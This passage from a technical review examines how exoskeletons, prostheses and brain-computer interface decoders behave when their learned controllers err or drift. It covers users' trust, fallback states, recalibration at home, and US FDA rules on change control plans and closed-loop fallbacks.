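In *Users Maintain Task Accuracy and Gait Characteristics During Missed Exoskeleton Actuations* (Wu, Baum and colleagues, 2022), 15 able-bodied people walked on a treadmill in powered ankle boots and aimed each step at a projected target. After half an hour of practice, they walked 1,900 strides, and the boots gave no push on 32 of them, chosen at random. Participants placed their feet as accurately on those strides as before. Their ankles extended less, and they compensated by lifting the leg further at the hip.

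That compensation requires a strong hip and works against the exoskeleton's purpose of saving effort. It may also vary between people. Some users recover their step quickly, while others overcompensate at the hip or ankle and use more energy than necessary, according to DeLacey's *Even robots make mistakes*, a University of Michigan article on walking with imperfect exoskeletons.

The hip and knee returned to normal within about two strides, but the ankle took about five. Part of that lag may come from the boots, which restored the torque gradually over one to three strides. Wu and colleagues found no lasting change between the first and second halves of the test. They concluded that participants still trusted the boots, but they inferred this from how participants walked and did not ask them about trust.

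In *Impact of Imperfect Exoskeleton Algorithms on Step Characteristics, Task Performance, and Perception*, Wu and Stirling (2023) had 22 able-bodied people try five controllers that randomly skipped assistance on between 0% and 10% of strides. Half of the participants started with the perfect controller and half with the worst. Everyone used each controller twice and rated each trial from 1 to 5. The earlier claim that trust falls when assistance disappears on 2–5% of steps comes from this experiment.

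| Strides without torque | Predictability | Support for the user's actions | Likelihood of using it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.93 | 3.98 | 3.95 |
| 2% | 3.16 | 3.64 | 3.23 |
| 5% | 2.66 | 3.43 | 2.82 |
| 7% | 2.64 | 3.57 | 2.82 |
| 10% | 2.53 | 3.33 | 2.14 |

The 2–5% figure is where two of the averages fall below 3, the middle of the scale. The largest drop in predictability came earlier, between 0% and 2%, so the figure is not a safe limit. On the predictability question, 3 meant "moderately predictable", so falling below it is not quite a change from approval to disapproval. None of the questions mentioned trust.

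Participants also lost a larger share of the assistance than the share of strides skipped. After each skipped stride, the boots gave 50% of the normal torque, then 80%, then 100%. Each error therefore removed 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7 strides' worth of assistance, and a controller that skipped 5% of strides withheld up to 8.5% of the total. The experiment cannot separate dislike of the gaps from dislike of the weak strides that followed.

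The ratings fell without a matching decline in performance. Ten of the 22 participants had an average foot placement outside the acceptable range around the target in at least one trial, but three or four did so in each round with the perfect controller, and the same number with the worst one. A designer who looked only at foot placement would have concluded that skipped strides hardly mattered. Many participants also rated themselves as more accurate than they were, so relying on users to report their own decline would have missed some of it.

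Both experiments excluded anyone who used a walking aid. *Measuring Trust for Exoskeleton Systems* (Stirling, Wu and Peng, 2024) adopts a definition of trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Healthy people on a treadmill face uncertainty but little vulnerability. No experiment was found that unexpectedly removed the torque from people who need it to walk, and such an experiment would be hard to run safely.

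### Feeding wrong decisions to a prosthetic leg

A powered above-knee prosthesis uses different control modes for level ground, ramps and stairs, and a learned classifier often chooses the mode. In *Effects of Locomotion Mode Recognition Errors on Volitional Control*, Zhang, Liu and Huang (2015) deliberately put such a leg into the wrong mode. Five able-bodied people and two above-knee amputees wore it while the researchers varied the type of error, its duration and its timing within the stride. They measured stability and asked participants how stable they felt.

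Many errors did no harm. The effect depended on the phase of the stride and on how much the error changed the mechanical work at the knee:

W = ∫ τ ω dt

If a wrong mode adds 20 newton-metres of torque while the knee turns at 2 radians per second, it adds 4 joules of energy in a tenth of a second and 12 in three tenths. Shipman (2014), in a North Carolina State University news release on the experiment, reports that errors were more noticeable when they lasted longer or when the user's weight was on the prosthesis. A quick handover can therefore make an error harmless even if the monitor could not prevent it.

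Zhang and colleagues propose judging classifiers by "critical errors", the ones that disturb the user's balance. The same measure would suit monitors, because two monitors with equal recall could differ greatly in safety if one catches harmless misclassifications and the other catches the errors that make a loaded knee buckle. The evidence for how to separate critical errors from harmless ones is limited, though, because it comes from only two amputees.

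Mistakes are most dangerous when the terrain changes. *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities* gives the example of someone at the top of a staircase about to go down. Errors during steady walking are less likely to cause injury, but users find them harder to anticipate and more frustrating. According to the review *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics*, confusing level ground with an upward ramp often matters little because the leg behaves similarly in both modes, but confusing it with downward stairs can cause a catastrophic loss of balance.

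A handover is also a change of mode, so its timing within the stride matters. *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses*, another review, notes that Zhang's group has proposed a range of safe times for switching modes when the terrain changes. If a monitor raises an alarm outside such a range, it might be better to let the leg finish the step before handing over control.

### Wrong action and missing action

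Tourk and colleagues suggest that an exoskeleton may do more harm by pushing when it should be off than by staying off when it should push. A push while the foot is in the air could trip the wearer. In the skipped-stride experiments, participants kept their footing when the torque disappeared, which fits this view, but the experiments included no pushes at the wrong time for comparison.

*Physiology-informed layered sensing for intelligent human-exoskeleton interaction* (2025) describes the opposite test. Seven people walked outdoors in a soft ankle exoskeleton that gave no assistance but occasionally applied a small push at the wrong point in the stride. The pushes stayed below 0.3 newton-metres per kilogram of body weight. Each person did 20 trials and pressed a button to end a trial when they felt unstable. Because the exoskeleton gave no assistance that could be taken away, this experiment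 cannot rank the two kinds of error either. A fair comparison would expose the same people to both kinds of error at the same points in the stride.

Some designers already treat wrong detections as more serious than missed ones. In *Feasibility of a Sensor-Based Gait Event Detection Algorithm*, software detects points in the stride so that electrical stimulation can make the right muscle contract. The paper classes a detection at the wrong time as hazardous because it could trigger a contraction that does not fit the movement. In tests with a robotic gait trainer, the software detected 98.1% of events on average, and wrong detections averaged 0.3%. In one recording, wrong detections reached 13.4% on one side, possibly because someone had adjusted the harness. The paper considers that rate intolerable but does not say the same of missed detections, which reached 9.3% in the other recordings.

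How dangerous a missing action is compared with a wrong one depends on what the wearer can still rely on when the device does nothing. If an exoskeleton misses a push, the wearer still has their own ankle. If a prosthetic knee fails to bend as the leg swings forward, nothing else will bend it and the foot may catch the ground, so a missing action from a prosthesis can be as dangerous as a wrong one.

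### A safe state for each device

The table compares what common devices can do when the learned controller gives up control. The comparison is based on how the devices work and does not rank tested designs.

| Device | Possible safe state | When it can do harm | A less risky alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle exoskeleton | No torque | The wearer needs the torque to stay upright | Fade the torque, or keep a fixed level of support |
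| Powered prosthetic knee | Locked | The leg has to swing, or the user is on stairs | Support the knee under load and free it in swing |
| Powered wheelchair | Stopped, brakes on | The user is crossing a road, or a sudden stop throws them forward | Slow down and allow crawling speed through a second control |
| Prosthetic hand | Grip held | The hand is on a hot pan or someone's arm | Add a manual release |
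| Prosthetic hand | Grip released | The hand is holding a hot drink or a handrail | Hold until the user confirms |
| Computer cursor | Frozen | The user needs the cursor to call for help | Keep a separate call button active |

The knee is the hardest case because it must switch between moving freely and supporting weight twice in every stride. A controller that misjudges the phase may free the knee just as it takes the user's weight. *Whole Body Awareness for Controlling a Robotic Transfemoral Prosthesis* reports that when the software misread the start of walking, it could unlock the knee while the prosthesis was the only leg on the ground, as happened with one participant. Errors at the start or end of walking lasted no more than one stride, and participants did not report any trouble. Still, a fallback that alternately frees and supports the knee should get its timing from a separate source,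 such as a load sensor in the shin, rather than from the component that has just failed.

Doing nothing is sometimes the most dangerous choice, as with a lunar lander, which falls if its engine stops. In *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019) had 20 people steer a simulated one. Near an obstacle, the software replaced the user's command with one from a controller that would have made the lander hover if it had run alone. Elsewhere, the software passed on user commands that broadly agreed with the controller's and blocked the rest. Participants completed significantly more manoeuvres with this help. The controller could make the lander hover because it had a good model of the lander, but an exoskeleton that has lost track of its wearer's movement may have no equally reliable way to hold the wearer up.

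### Warnings and takeover time

A warning helps only if the device can stay safe until the user responds. A cursor can stay frozen for minutes, and a wheelchair can usually stay stopped unless it is in the road. In the timeline above, a tone at 0.55 seconds would come after the unwanted push, but the user could still learn from it why the torque had gone, which might make the device feel more predictable. Wu and Stirling's participants got no explanation for the skipped strides, so their ratings do not show how much one would help.

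The user also has to be able to perceive the signal. Someone with a spinal cord injury may not feel a vibration at the ankle, and someone watching their feet on a staircase should not have to look at a screen.

Researchers in automated driving measure takeover time, from the warning until the driver is steering or braking. Those times are at best indirect evidence for assistive devices, whose users may have to regain balance, find a second input device or summon a caregiver before taking over. Impaired movement or speech can slow each of these steps. A person who takes over quickly may also still be unable to do the task. Designers would need to measure how long each user takes to take over with their actual fallback, including on days when they are tired.

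### Keeping control and the work it takes

Users may object to losing control even when the device is right. *Online User Assessment for Minimal Intervention During Task-Based Robotic Assistance* (Kalinowska, Fitzsimons and colleagues, 2018) cites studies in which users of assistive devices generally wanted to keep as much control as possible and gave it up only for a large improvement. Strict obstacle avoidance, for example, stops wheelchair users from driving close to a wall when they mean to. This is a reason to let users overrule a monitor wherever a mistake would not be dangerous.

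Kalinowska and colleagues tried to limit interference by blocking a command only if it would make matters worse over the next few moments. Their filter allowed other commands even if they differed from what the software would have done. In simulation, it blocked almost none of a skilled user's commands and about half of all random ones. The difference was much smaller among eighteen healthy volunteers who used the filter while balancing a virtual pendulum. Their unassisted success rate correlated at only −0.14 with the share of commands blocked, so skill explained about 2% of the variation, and a capable user could still have many commands blocked.

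Controlling a robot arm manually also takes work when the user has to switch the joystick between moving the gripper and turning it. In *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), 11 non-disabled people did kitchen tasks this way. A trial took 112 seconds on average, with 11 mode switches and 53 pauses in joystick input, about one pause every two seconds. A redesigned set of modes cut this to 77 seconds, 7 switches and 31 pauses. A learned mapping that needed no mode switches took 127 seconds, so removing the switches did not by itself make the arm easier to use. Better manual controls reduce the time and effort the user spends after every handover, including those caused by false alarms.

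The pauses also matter for deciding when to resume assistance, because a robot that did so whenever the joystick was still could interrupt someone who was only working out the next move. Many commercial prostheses and orthoses change modes only after a deliberate action by the user, and the review of leg devices suggests that safety is the reason. A similar action could confirm that assistance should resume, if the user can perform it reliably.

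## What months of home use show

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers set up the device, chose the tasks and stayed nearby. At home, users decide when to use the device and what to use it for, and researchers usually have no known target to check its output against. Evidence from home use therefore relies on users' own judgements and on indirect signs, such as how often they recalibrate the device and whether they keep using it.

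### Nearly two years with T15

Card and colleagues report that T15, the man with ALS described earlier, used his speech and cursor decoders at home for 3,801 hours between day 25 and day 678 after his implant surgery. At first a research assistant had to be present, which limited him to two to four sessions a week. From day 281, the trial's regulatory permission allowed his care partners to connect the equipment themselves. He then used it on 364 of 397 days, for an average of 9.5 hours a day, compared with 3.7 before. He talked to family and friends with it, wrote emails, joined video calls and kept a full-time job.

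Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound T15 is attempting. A language model turns these estimates into the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. T15 produced 183,060 sentences this way, at an average of 56 words per minute, and rated their accuracy himself.

| T15's rating | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Correct at once | 53.3% |
| Correct after he edited it | 12.9% |
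| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | 7.7% |

The first three rows add up to the 92% that Card and colleagues report as at least mostly correct. This includes sentences T15 repaired himself, but those averaged only 1.3 wrong words out of 10.5, so most would probably have counted as mostly correct without the repairs.

T15 used "mostly correct" when at least about two-thirds of the words were right, so the category includes even sentences like "very decision because you will see so many jokes". Another example, about someone creating a video game for killer whales, is grammatical but partly wrong. Because the language model tends to produce plausible sentences, a listener may not notice an error that is obvious to T15.

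In the prompted tests described earlier, the decoder got over 99% of words right in voiced speech and 96.5% in silent speech, which he came to use at home. These are percentages of words, so they are not comparable with the 92%. For similar reasons, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) decline to pool scores from different tasks and participants in their survey of the field, *Brain-to-Language Decoding*. Word accuracy can still be roughly converted to sentence accuracy. His home sentences averaged 10.7 words. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 99% per word would make about 90% of sentences that long entirely correct, and 96.5% would make about 68% correct. At home, 53.3% were entirely correct. Silent speech seems to explain part of the gap, and the rest suggests that free conversation was harder to decode than prompted sentences. Card and colleagues also say that accuracy was not consistently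 as high in conversation.

Only T15 knows what he meant to say, so he is the best judge available. He also had a reason to rate sentences honestly, because the software used his ratings to refit the decoder. He estimated that he pressed the wrong button for fewer than 1% of sentences. But the paper's *Peer Review File* confirms that the researchers had no way to check his ratings. The ratings also cannot show whether he learned to avoid words that the decoder handled badly, or whether his idea of "mostly correct" changed over two years. The share of correct sentences rose over time, but the decoder, the interface and his way of speaking all changed too.

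### Refitting on confirmed sentences

The pseudo-label methods described earlier have to guess what the user intended. With speech, T15 can read the decoder's guess and confirm it, which turns it into a true label. The refit then works as follows:

1. The researchers train the network on all earlier labelled data, which consist of prompted sentences and home sentences that T15 confirmed. For the network in use from day 600, this took 24 to 36 hours on one graphics card.
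2. After the first five or six new sentences of the day, the software creates a correction specific to that day. The network adds it to the incoming signals to compensate for changes since earlier days.
3. When T15 confirms a sentence, the software converts the text into speech sounds and stores them with the neural recording. Sentences that he edits and then rates as fully correct appear to count as well.
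4. Each new example has a 67% chance of joining the training set and a 33% chance of being held out for testing.
5. The software refits the network on batches of 64 examples, drawn from the current day and three earlier days chosen at random. The older examples make it harder for the network to fit itself too closely to a few new sentences.
6. The refit proceeds ten batches at a time, up to 500 batches per session. The software keeps the new weights only if the network does better on the held-out examples.

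The last step offers some protection against the failure described earlier, in which a decoder refits itself on its own mistakes. The test is weak early in the day, because on average only two of the first six sentences are held out. The software may also compare versions up to 50 times in a session, so it could accept some changes that look better by chance.

The labels are also a selective sample. About a third of the sentences contained errors that T15 never corrected, and these provided no confirmed text. He mostly corrected sentences that were already nearly right, so a name or topic that the decoder always garbled might never reach the training set. He could get around this by spelling the word out, which the interface allowed. He could also read up to 20 prompted sentences at the start of a day, which supply labels no matter how badly the decoder performs.

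T15's signals were fairly stable. More than 90% of the electrodes on each array still picked up spikes 19 months after surgery. The researchers also mapped how much each electrode's activity changed when he spoke. On three of the four arrays, maps made more than 18 months apart had a cosine similarity above 0.6. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one for T5's decoder weights, whose similarity fell to 0.33 in one to two weeks. T15's maps show how strongly each electrode responds to speaking in general, and the electrodes could keep those strengths while responding to different sounds. The home ratings also cannot show how long a fixed decoder would have lasted, because the software kept refitting the speech decoder.

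### The cursor's daily calibration

T15 did not rate cursor movements, and the cursor decoder changed only when he chose to recalibrate it with prescribed targets. With the linear decoder, he needed an average of 2.0 minutes to gain control on a new day and spent an average of 16.9 minutes a day on calibration in total. On day 654, the researchers replaced it with a recurrent network, and the averages dropped to 0.8 and 9.2 minutes. He used the cursor for about two hours a day, so calibration time was equivalent to roughly 14% of that time before the change and 8% after.

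The recurrent network learned from up to 44 earlier calibration sessions, and its weights stayed fixed during use. The daily task only updated the average level and spread of each signal and trained the separate click decoder. T11 used a similar recurrent network for about three months before it failed. T15's results with the new network cover at most 25 days, too few to show whether it would last any longer. The researchers had also made the calibration task harder and more varied on day 621, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the network.

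According to the *Peer Review File*, T15 might start another calibration when he noticed his control getting worse, so he was acting as the monitor. The screen showed the angle error during calibration, and he stopped when he was satisfied. Relying on the user avoids the false alarms of an automatic monitor, but the user must notice the decline and still be able to reach the calibration button.

### Catching errors before they matter

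T15 reaches that button with his eye tracker, so he can stop or recalibrate a failing neural cursor without having to use it.

He also sees each decoded sentence before deciding whether the computer should speak it or type it. A sentence can wait for this check because a few seconds' delay does little harm. The newer speech decoder took a median of 1.8 seconds to settle on the final wording. Mouse clicks happen without such a pause, so to limit accidental ones, the software requires a minimum share of the readings within 70 milliseconds to indicate a click. T15 often lowered this minimum from 80% to 60%, which made clicking easier but allowed more false clicks. This fits the earlier finding with muscle signals, where users wanted less strict settings than those that produced the fewest errors.

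A reviewer of the paper pointed out that gaze control often fails in late-stage ALS. The researchers replied that T15 could operate the whole interface with the neural cursor, although he nearly always preferred gaze. If he lost gaze control, he would depend on the same implanted arrays to speak, to move the cursor and to report a failure of either. On days when the cursor worked poorly, he would also find it harder to rate sentences, so the speech decoder would receive fewer labels.

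The speech decoder also ran while he slept, and it sometimes detected speech that was not there and produced nonsense sentences. The researchers assumed he was probably asleep or very tired whenever there was no gaze data for two minutes or more. They counted 3,714 sentences from these periods, compared with 139,364 from when he was alert. On 37% of days, the decoder produced at least five sentences while he was probably asleep or very tired.

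The same rule could pause the decoder automatically, but the researchers used it only to sort the data afterwards. In live use, it might silence T15 when he spoke while looking away from the screen or when the eye tracker lost him. They also measured how far the network's estimated speech sounds differed from those in the language model's final sentence. On the day in their example, the difference tended to be larger when his neural signals were weaker, as they were when he seemed tired. A monitor could compute this difference without knowing what he meant to say, but nobody has reported its recall or false-alarm rate.

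### What other people still do

Care partners connect the recording equipment to two sockets fixed to T15's skull and turn on the computers. This takes about 20 minutes, after which he can use the system for up to 19 hours without their help. They disconnect it afterwards. The four computers sit on a large wheeled rack, so he can use the system around his home and on his balcony but cannot take it away from home.

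The research team also kept fixing bugs, adding features he asked for, training new decoders and holding up to two research sessions a week. "Independent" use therefore means that no researcher had to be in the room. His use of the system does not show how well it would work for a household without a research team. The care partners' views are missing because they were not participants in the trial and the researchers were not authorised to publish their conversations.

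Without the decoder, T15 could communicate at 6.8 words per minute through people trained to understand his speech, or at 6.3 with a head-operated mouse. At 56 words per minute, the decoder was about eight times as fast, so he had good reason to put up with its errors and daily setup.

The number of sentences makes the results more precise for T15 but doesn't show how well an implant would work for the next user. Even if researchers had picked one person at random from everyone who might receive such an implant, and it had worked, the success rate could still be as low as 5%, the lower limit at 95% confidence. T15 was not picked at random, and a report on two years of home use can come only from an implant that lasts two years. Card and colleagues do not report the trial's main safety outcomes, so their paper cannot show how often implants fail or cause harm.

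### Recalibrating a prosthetic arm

Prostheses are easier to test on several people at home. In *Myoelectric Pattern Recognition Outperforms Direct Control for Transhumeral Amputees*, Hargrove, Miller and colleagues (2017) ran a randomized trial with eight men who had above-elbow amputations and nerves rerouted into their remaining muscles. Each man used the same motorised arm at home with a learned classifier and with direct control, in which the strength of individual muscle signals drives the motors. He used each method for at least six weeks, in random order. Direct control required the men to switch modes to move the third of the arm's three joints. They could recalibrate the classifier at any time by pressing a switch on the socket.

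The men recalibrated 32.6 times on average, but their counts ranged from 7 to 73, with a standard deviation of about 23. The published "± 8.2" is the standard error of the average, which understates how much the men differed. Hours of wear also varied, so the last column below gives hours of wear per recalibration.

| Participant | Hours worn with classifier | Recalibrations | Hours per recalibration |
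|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27.9 | 20 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 73.0 | 38 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 15.0 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 183.6 | 73 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 366.9 | 56 | 6.6 |
| 7 | 128.5 | 18 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 301.6 | 39 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 85.1 | 10 | 8.5 |

Participant 1 had the fewest recalibrations, but only because he hardly wore the arm. Four of the men recalibrated about every two hours of wear, and the other four about every seven or eight hours. The second group may have recalibrated mainly when they put the arm on, but the published counts do not include the reasons. A user could have recalibrated because control had failed, because he expected it to fail, or because he wanted to improve control that was already adequate.

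Seven of the eight participants preferred the classifier, mostly because they did not have to switch modes. The exception was participant 6, who recalibrated most often relative to how long he wore the arm and did worse with the classifier on every test. Participants 8, 1 and 3 also recalibrated often but still preferred the classifier.

After the home period, the men moved three clothespins in 90 seconds on average with the classifier and 137 seconds with direct control. In a test of grasping everyday objects, their scores improved over the weeks at home with the classifier but not with direct control. The two controllers did not differ significantly in a block-moving task, which needs no mode switching. Two of the researchers had a financial interest in Coapt, a company that sells pattern-recognition controllers, although the trial used none of its products.

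The offline error rates described earlier for similar users, which exceeded 40% between calibrations, would suggest worse results than these. People at home can correct mistakes or recalibrate, and they compare the classifier with an alternative that also has faults. Men in the trial reported unintended movements with both types of control.

### When calibration fails

Recalibration does not always restore control. In *User experience of controlling the DEKA Arm with EMG pattern recognition* (Resnik, Acluche and Klinger, 2018), 12 people with arm amputations described using Coapt's classifier with the DEKA Arm, a prosthesis with more powered movements than most. Eleven completed 14 to 40 hours of training, but two of them still did not have enough control to take the arm home.

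Several users said control was good after calibration and then faded. One found that control changed as the remaining part of her arm swelled or shrank with the temperature. Another sweated so much in summer that the prosthetic arm became oversensitive and overshot. The prosthetic arm's weight also shifted the electrodes when users reached out, so a calibration made in one position worked less well in another.

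Fatigue could make the problem worse. One man said that when the arm stopped responding properly, he tensed his muscles harder, which tired him further. Recalibrating takes more muscle contractions, and another user felt his calibrations got worse as he repeated them. During calibration the arm runs through its movements by itself, and one woman thought the shaking altered the recorded signals. A third man sometimes succeeded at the first attempt and sometimes had to calibrate "six or seven times in a row". An automatic monitor that asked for a recalibration after every decline could therefore make things worse for a tired user.

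Seven people completed the home period of up to 12 weeks with the DEKA Arm. Two stopped using it well before the end, and another wore it for only one hour in the last three weeks. One of the two stopped soon after an upgrade added two more movements to control. Of the six who already had a prosthesis, four preferred its controls to the DEKA Arm's and two had no preference. They could take off a device that frustrated them and put on one they knew, so they lost much less by giving up than T15 would.

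The interviews cannot show how much of this was due to the classifier. Most users found the arm heavy, and the connection between it and the classifier was a prototype. Users needed an average of 3.9 repairs during the home period, and neither they nor the staff could always tell whether a fault lay in the arm or its controls. Resnik and colleagues also caution that more training might have improved users' opinions. The praise needs careful interpretation too, since one man who was impressed by how consistently the system worked had not worn it on 34 days because of sweating.

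### Unpredictability without a learned controller

Some of these problems also affect simpler prostheses. In *Addressing unpredictability may be the key to improving performance* (Chadwell, Kenney and colleagues, 2021), 20 people tested their own prescribed hands, which only open and close. These hands use direct control, so they have no classifier to recalibrate.

The researchers first used an elastic bandage to hold the electrodes firmly against the skin. Participants opened or closed the hand as quickly as they could when a light came on. They then repeated the test with the electrodes in their usual socket, with and without a 500-gram load on the hand. If reaction times varied more in the socket, the extra variation probably came from poor contact between electrodes and skin. Participants also raised and lowered the arm without trying to move the hand, while the researchers counted any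 movements the hand made.

People's skill at producing muscle signals on a screen was only weakly related to how well they used the prosthetic hand to pick up a cylinder and put it in a tube. Unwanted or incorrect hand movements were related to nearly all measures of how participants moved and where they looked during the task. Longer delays between signal and movement were unexpectedly associated with better performance, but these are correlations and may reflect other differences between people or their prostheses. If poor electrode contact causes much of the unpredictability, a better classifier would solve only part of the problem. Direct control would also be a less dependable fallback than it seems, because a loose electrode could disrupt it as well as the classifier.

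Better control of muscle-controlled prostheses may not lead to more use. Chadwell and colleagues note that many people report giving up these prostheses and often cite poor control as a reason. But in an earlier analysis, the same team found that none of their laboratory measures of how well people could use the hand correlated with hours of wear or with how evenly people used their two arms in everyday life. These two measures of everyday use didn't correlate with each other either, so someone may wear a prosthesis all day and do most things with the other hand.

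## What medical-device rules require

T15 uses his decoders, which are not on sale, in a clinical trial under an investigational device exemption from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which allows researchers to test an unapproved device on people. Such an exemption can specify who must be present, and permission to sell a device also limits how its controller may change afterwards.

### One participant's permission

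The exemption had to be amended before T15 could use the speech decoder at home without researchers, which he began doing on day 281. According to the dates Card and colleagues give, he had by then used it under supervision for over eight months and had been able to correct its sentences on screen since day 227. The researchers added neural control of his own computer's cursor on day 358.

From day 281, the amendment also made T15 and his care partners responsible for noticing faults and responding to them. Before then, a researcher in the room could stop a session or call a colleague. The trial kept its other safeguards, including oversight by the review boards of two institutions.

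An exemption allows a trial of a device but not its sale. During T15's trial, the researchers replaced both decoders with new types. A manufacturer would probably need the FDA's agreement before making similar changes to a device on the market.

### Law, guidance and standards

Under US law, a manufacturer generally has to file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. This section lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

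The FDA's guidance on what to put in a plan is not binding. "Should" marks a recommendation, and a manufacturer may take another route that satisfies the law. The agency first finalised this guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024, and in February 2026 its website listed the reissued version (2025) as final. Both versions describe a plan with the same three parts. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the reissued version also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still require a new submission. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a broader document on the whole life of a device, came out as a draft marked "not for implementation".

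Standards from bodies such as the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are voluntary unless a law adopts them. The FDA's binding quality rules have incorporated one such standard, ISO 13485, since 2 February 2026. The agency recommends but does not require IEC 60601-1-10, which covers devices that automatically control a bodily function, and it accepts equivalent methods.

### A decoder that refits every night

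Suppose a company sells an implanted cursor decoder that refits its weights each night, using pseudo-labels from the day's recordings. In the first part of its plan, the description of modifications, the company would list the specific changes it intends to make. It would also state that software makes them automatically, that they differ between users, and how often they occur. The FDA also suggests setting guardrails on automatic updates.

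A limit on how far a decoder's weights may rotate would be easy to check but hard to choose. Decoders fitted to T5's signals one to two weeks apart differed by a median of 71°, so a limit of 60° from the original decoder would soon block refits that a user like T5 needs. Limiting each night's change instead would let small errors add up.

In the second part, the modification protocol, the company explains how it will make and test each change. The FDA divides the protocol into four components, and the last column shows how each applies to the nightly decoder.

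| Component | What the plan covers | Nightly decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How the company collects data and keeps test data separate | Which recordings to use for refitting and which to hold back |
| Retraining | What may change, how, and what triggers it | Only the weights, by a fixed method, once a night |
| Performance evaluation | Measures, statistical tests and pass marks | The accuracy a new decoder must reach before use |
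| Update procedures | Installation, notice to users, monitoring | How the user learns of an update and can reverse it |

The third part, the impact assessment, compares the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others. If the decoder is refit nightly, the combined effect matters most, because the user could receive 365 new decoders a year.

### Testing each new version

The FDA says test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from other sites. That makes sense for a model that serves many patients, but weights fitted to one user can only be tested on that user. The manufacturer would probably have to validate the refitting procedure on many people and then check each new decoder on its user.

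The agency asks manufacturers how uncertain their reference standard (the best available version of the truth) is, and whether its errors are related to the device's own. The errors in pseudo-labels are related to the device's, because pseudo-labels derive from the decoder's output. Sentences that the user has confirmed, such as T15's, are a better standard.

Prompted targets would avoid the problem but take up the user's time. Suppose a new decoder has to hit at least 18 of 20 targets each morning before it goes into use. If the trials are independent, a decoder with a long-run success rate of 90% will pass on only 68% of mornings, while one with a rate of 80% will pass on 21%. More trials would distinguish the two decoders more reliably, but the nightly refit was meant to spare the user such trials.

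The FDA wants the modified device compared with both the original and the latest version. After a few months of drift, the original decoder may hardly work, so beating it on today's signals proves little. If each new decoder were compared only with the previous night's, a plan that tolerated a loss of one percentage point a night would allow a loss of 30 points in a month. The success rate the original decoder achieved when it was new would be a more useful benchmark.

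The agency also asks whether testing on stored data is enough or the user has to interact with the device. Recalibration methods for cursor decoders have ranked differently in tests on replayed recordings than in live use, so a plan that relied on recordings alone could lead to approving a poor refit or rejecting a good one.

If a new version fails its tests because of a problem with the planned change, the manufacturer should record the failure and not install that version. The user then keeps the previous day's decoder, which is usually safe for a night, but after a week of failed refits the old decoder may be the greater problem. The same applies to rolling back an update, which the FDA also asks manufacturers to consider.

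The guidance is voluntary, but a manufacturer must follow its plan once it is authorised. A manufacturer that departs from the plan would generally be selling an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, which can lead to seizure or an injunction.

### Does recalibration count as a change?

None of the six example devices in the FDA's 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans is an assistive controller, so a manufacturer has to use the general rule to decide whether decoder recalibration belongs in a plan. A plan is for changes that would otherwise need a new submission. If the FDA reviewed the recalibration procedure as part of the device, then when a user follows prescribed targets to recalibrate the decoder, the device is arguably just working as authorised. On this reading, the new weights, like a new setting, are not a modification.

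The rules are less clear about the nightly refit. The guidance expressly includes automatic model updates and changes tailored to individual patients, and a bad set of weights could make the device unsafe. A company could argue that its refitting procedure is also part of the original device, but that would be risky if it had not described the procedure and its limits to the FDA. The agency encourages manufacturers to discuss automatic updates and implanted devices with it before applying.

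A change to the recalibration method itself, such as replacing a linear decoder with a neural network or adding a new kind of input signal, is more clearly a modification of the product. A plan might cover such a change if the company had specified it in advance, but the device must keep its intended use, so a company that wanted to use its cursor decoder to steer a wheelchair would almost certainly need a new submission.

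### When automatic control fails

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives the most detailed US advice on fallbacks. Following IEC 60601-1-10, it defines a fallback mode as the mode or state a device enters when it stops automatic operation because it has detected a fault. The device need not switch off. In FDA's example, a drug pump that loses its sensor notifies the user and keeps delivering the drug at a preset rate.

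The FDA recommends that nothing in the fallback mode should hinder the user from taking over safely. Designers should consider how quickly users can react, whether they can reach the controls, and what training they need. The device should explain why it changed mode and what the user can do, warn the user when it is approaching its safe limits, and log mode changes. If the fallback relies on a response from the user, the manufacturer should verify that users can perform it. For a device meant for people with paralysis, a test on able-bodied volunteers would not show this.

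But many assistive devices seem to fall outside this guidance. It covers devices that adjust or maintain a physiologic variable, such as blood oxygen, by delivering or removing energy or a substance in response to a sensor on the patient. Its examples include ventilators, insulin pumps and anaesthesia machines. A cursor decoder delivers nothing to the body, and a prosthetic hand's motors move the hand without adjusting a physiologic variable. An exoskeleton delivers mechanical energy, but one that times its push by gait phase does not obviously adjust or maintain such a variable. A stimulator that contracts the leg muscles to hold the knee at a chosen angle fits the definition better.

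The guidance's list of examples is not exhaustive, and a manufacturer can ask the FDA about a particular device. The guidance leaves specific recommendations on machine learning to discussions with the agency, and lists long-term use as one of the further issues that implants may raise. Its advice on fallbacks may therefore be useful to the maker of a learned assistive controller, but may not cover everything the FDA expects.

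Other documents apply to particular types of device. The FDA's 2021 guidance on implanted brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis or amputation makes non-binding recommendations on laboratory testing and clinical trials. IEC 80601-2-78 is a safety standard for medical robots that physically interact with patients to support or restore movement, including rehabilitation exoskeletons. It excludes prosthetic limbs and electric wheelchairs, which have their own standards. ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal-care robots but excludes medical devices. Two similar exoskeletons could therefore fall under different standards if one is meant for people recovering from a stroke and the other helps healthy people walk.

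### Human oversight in the European Union

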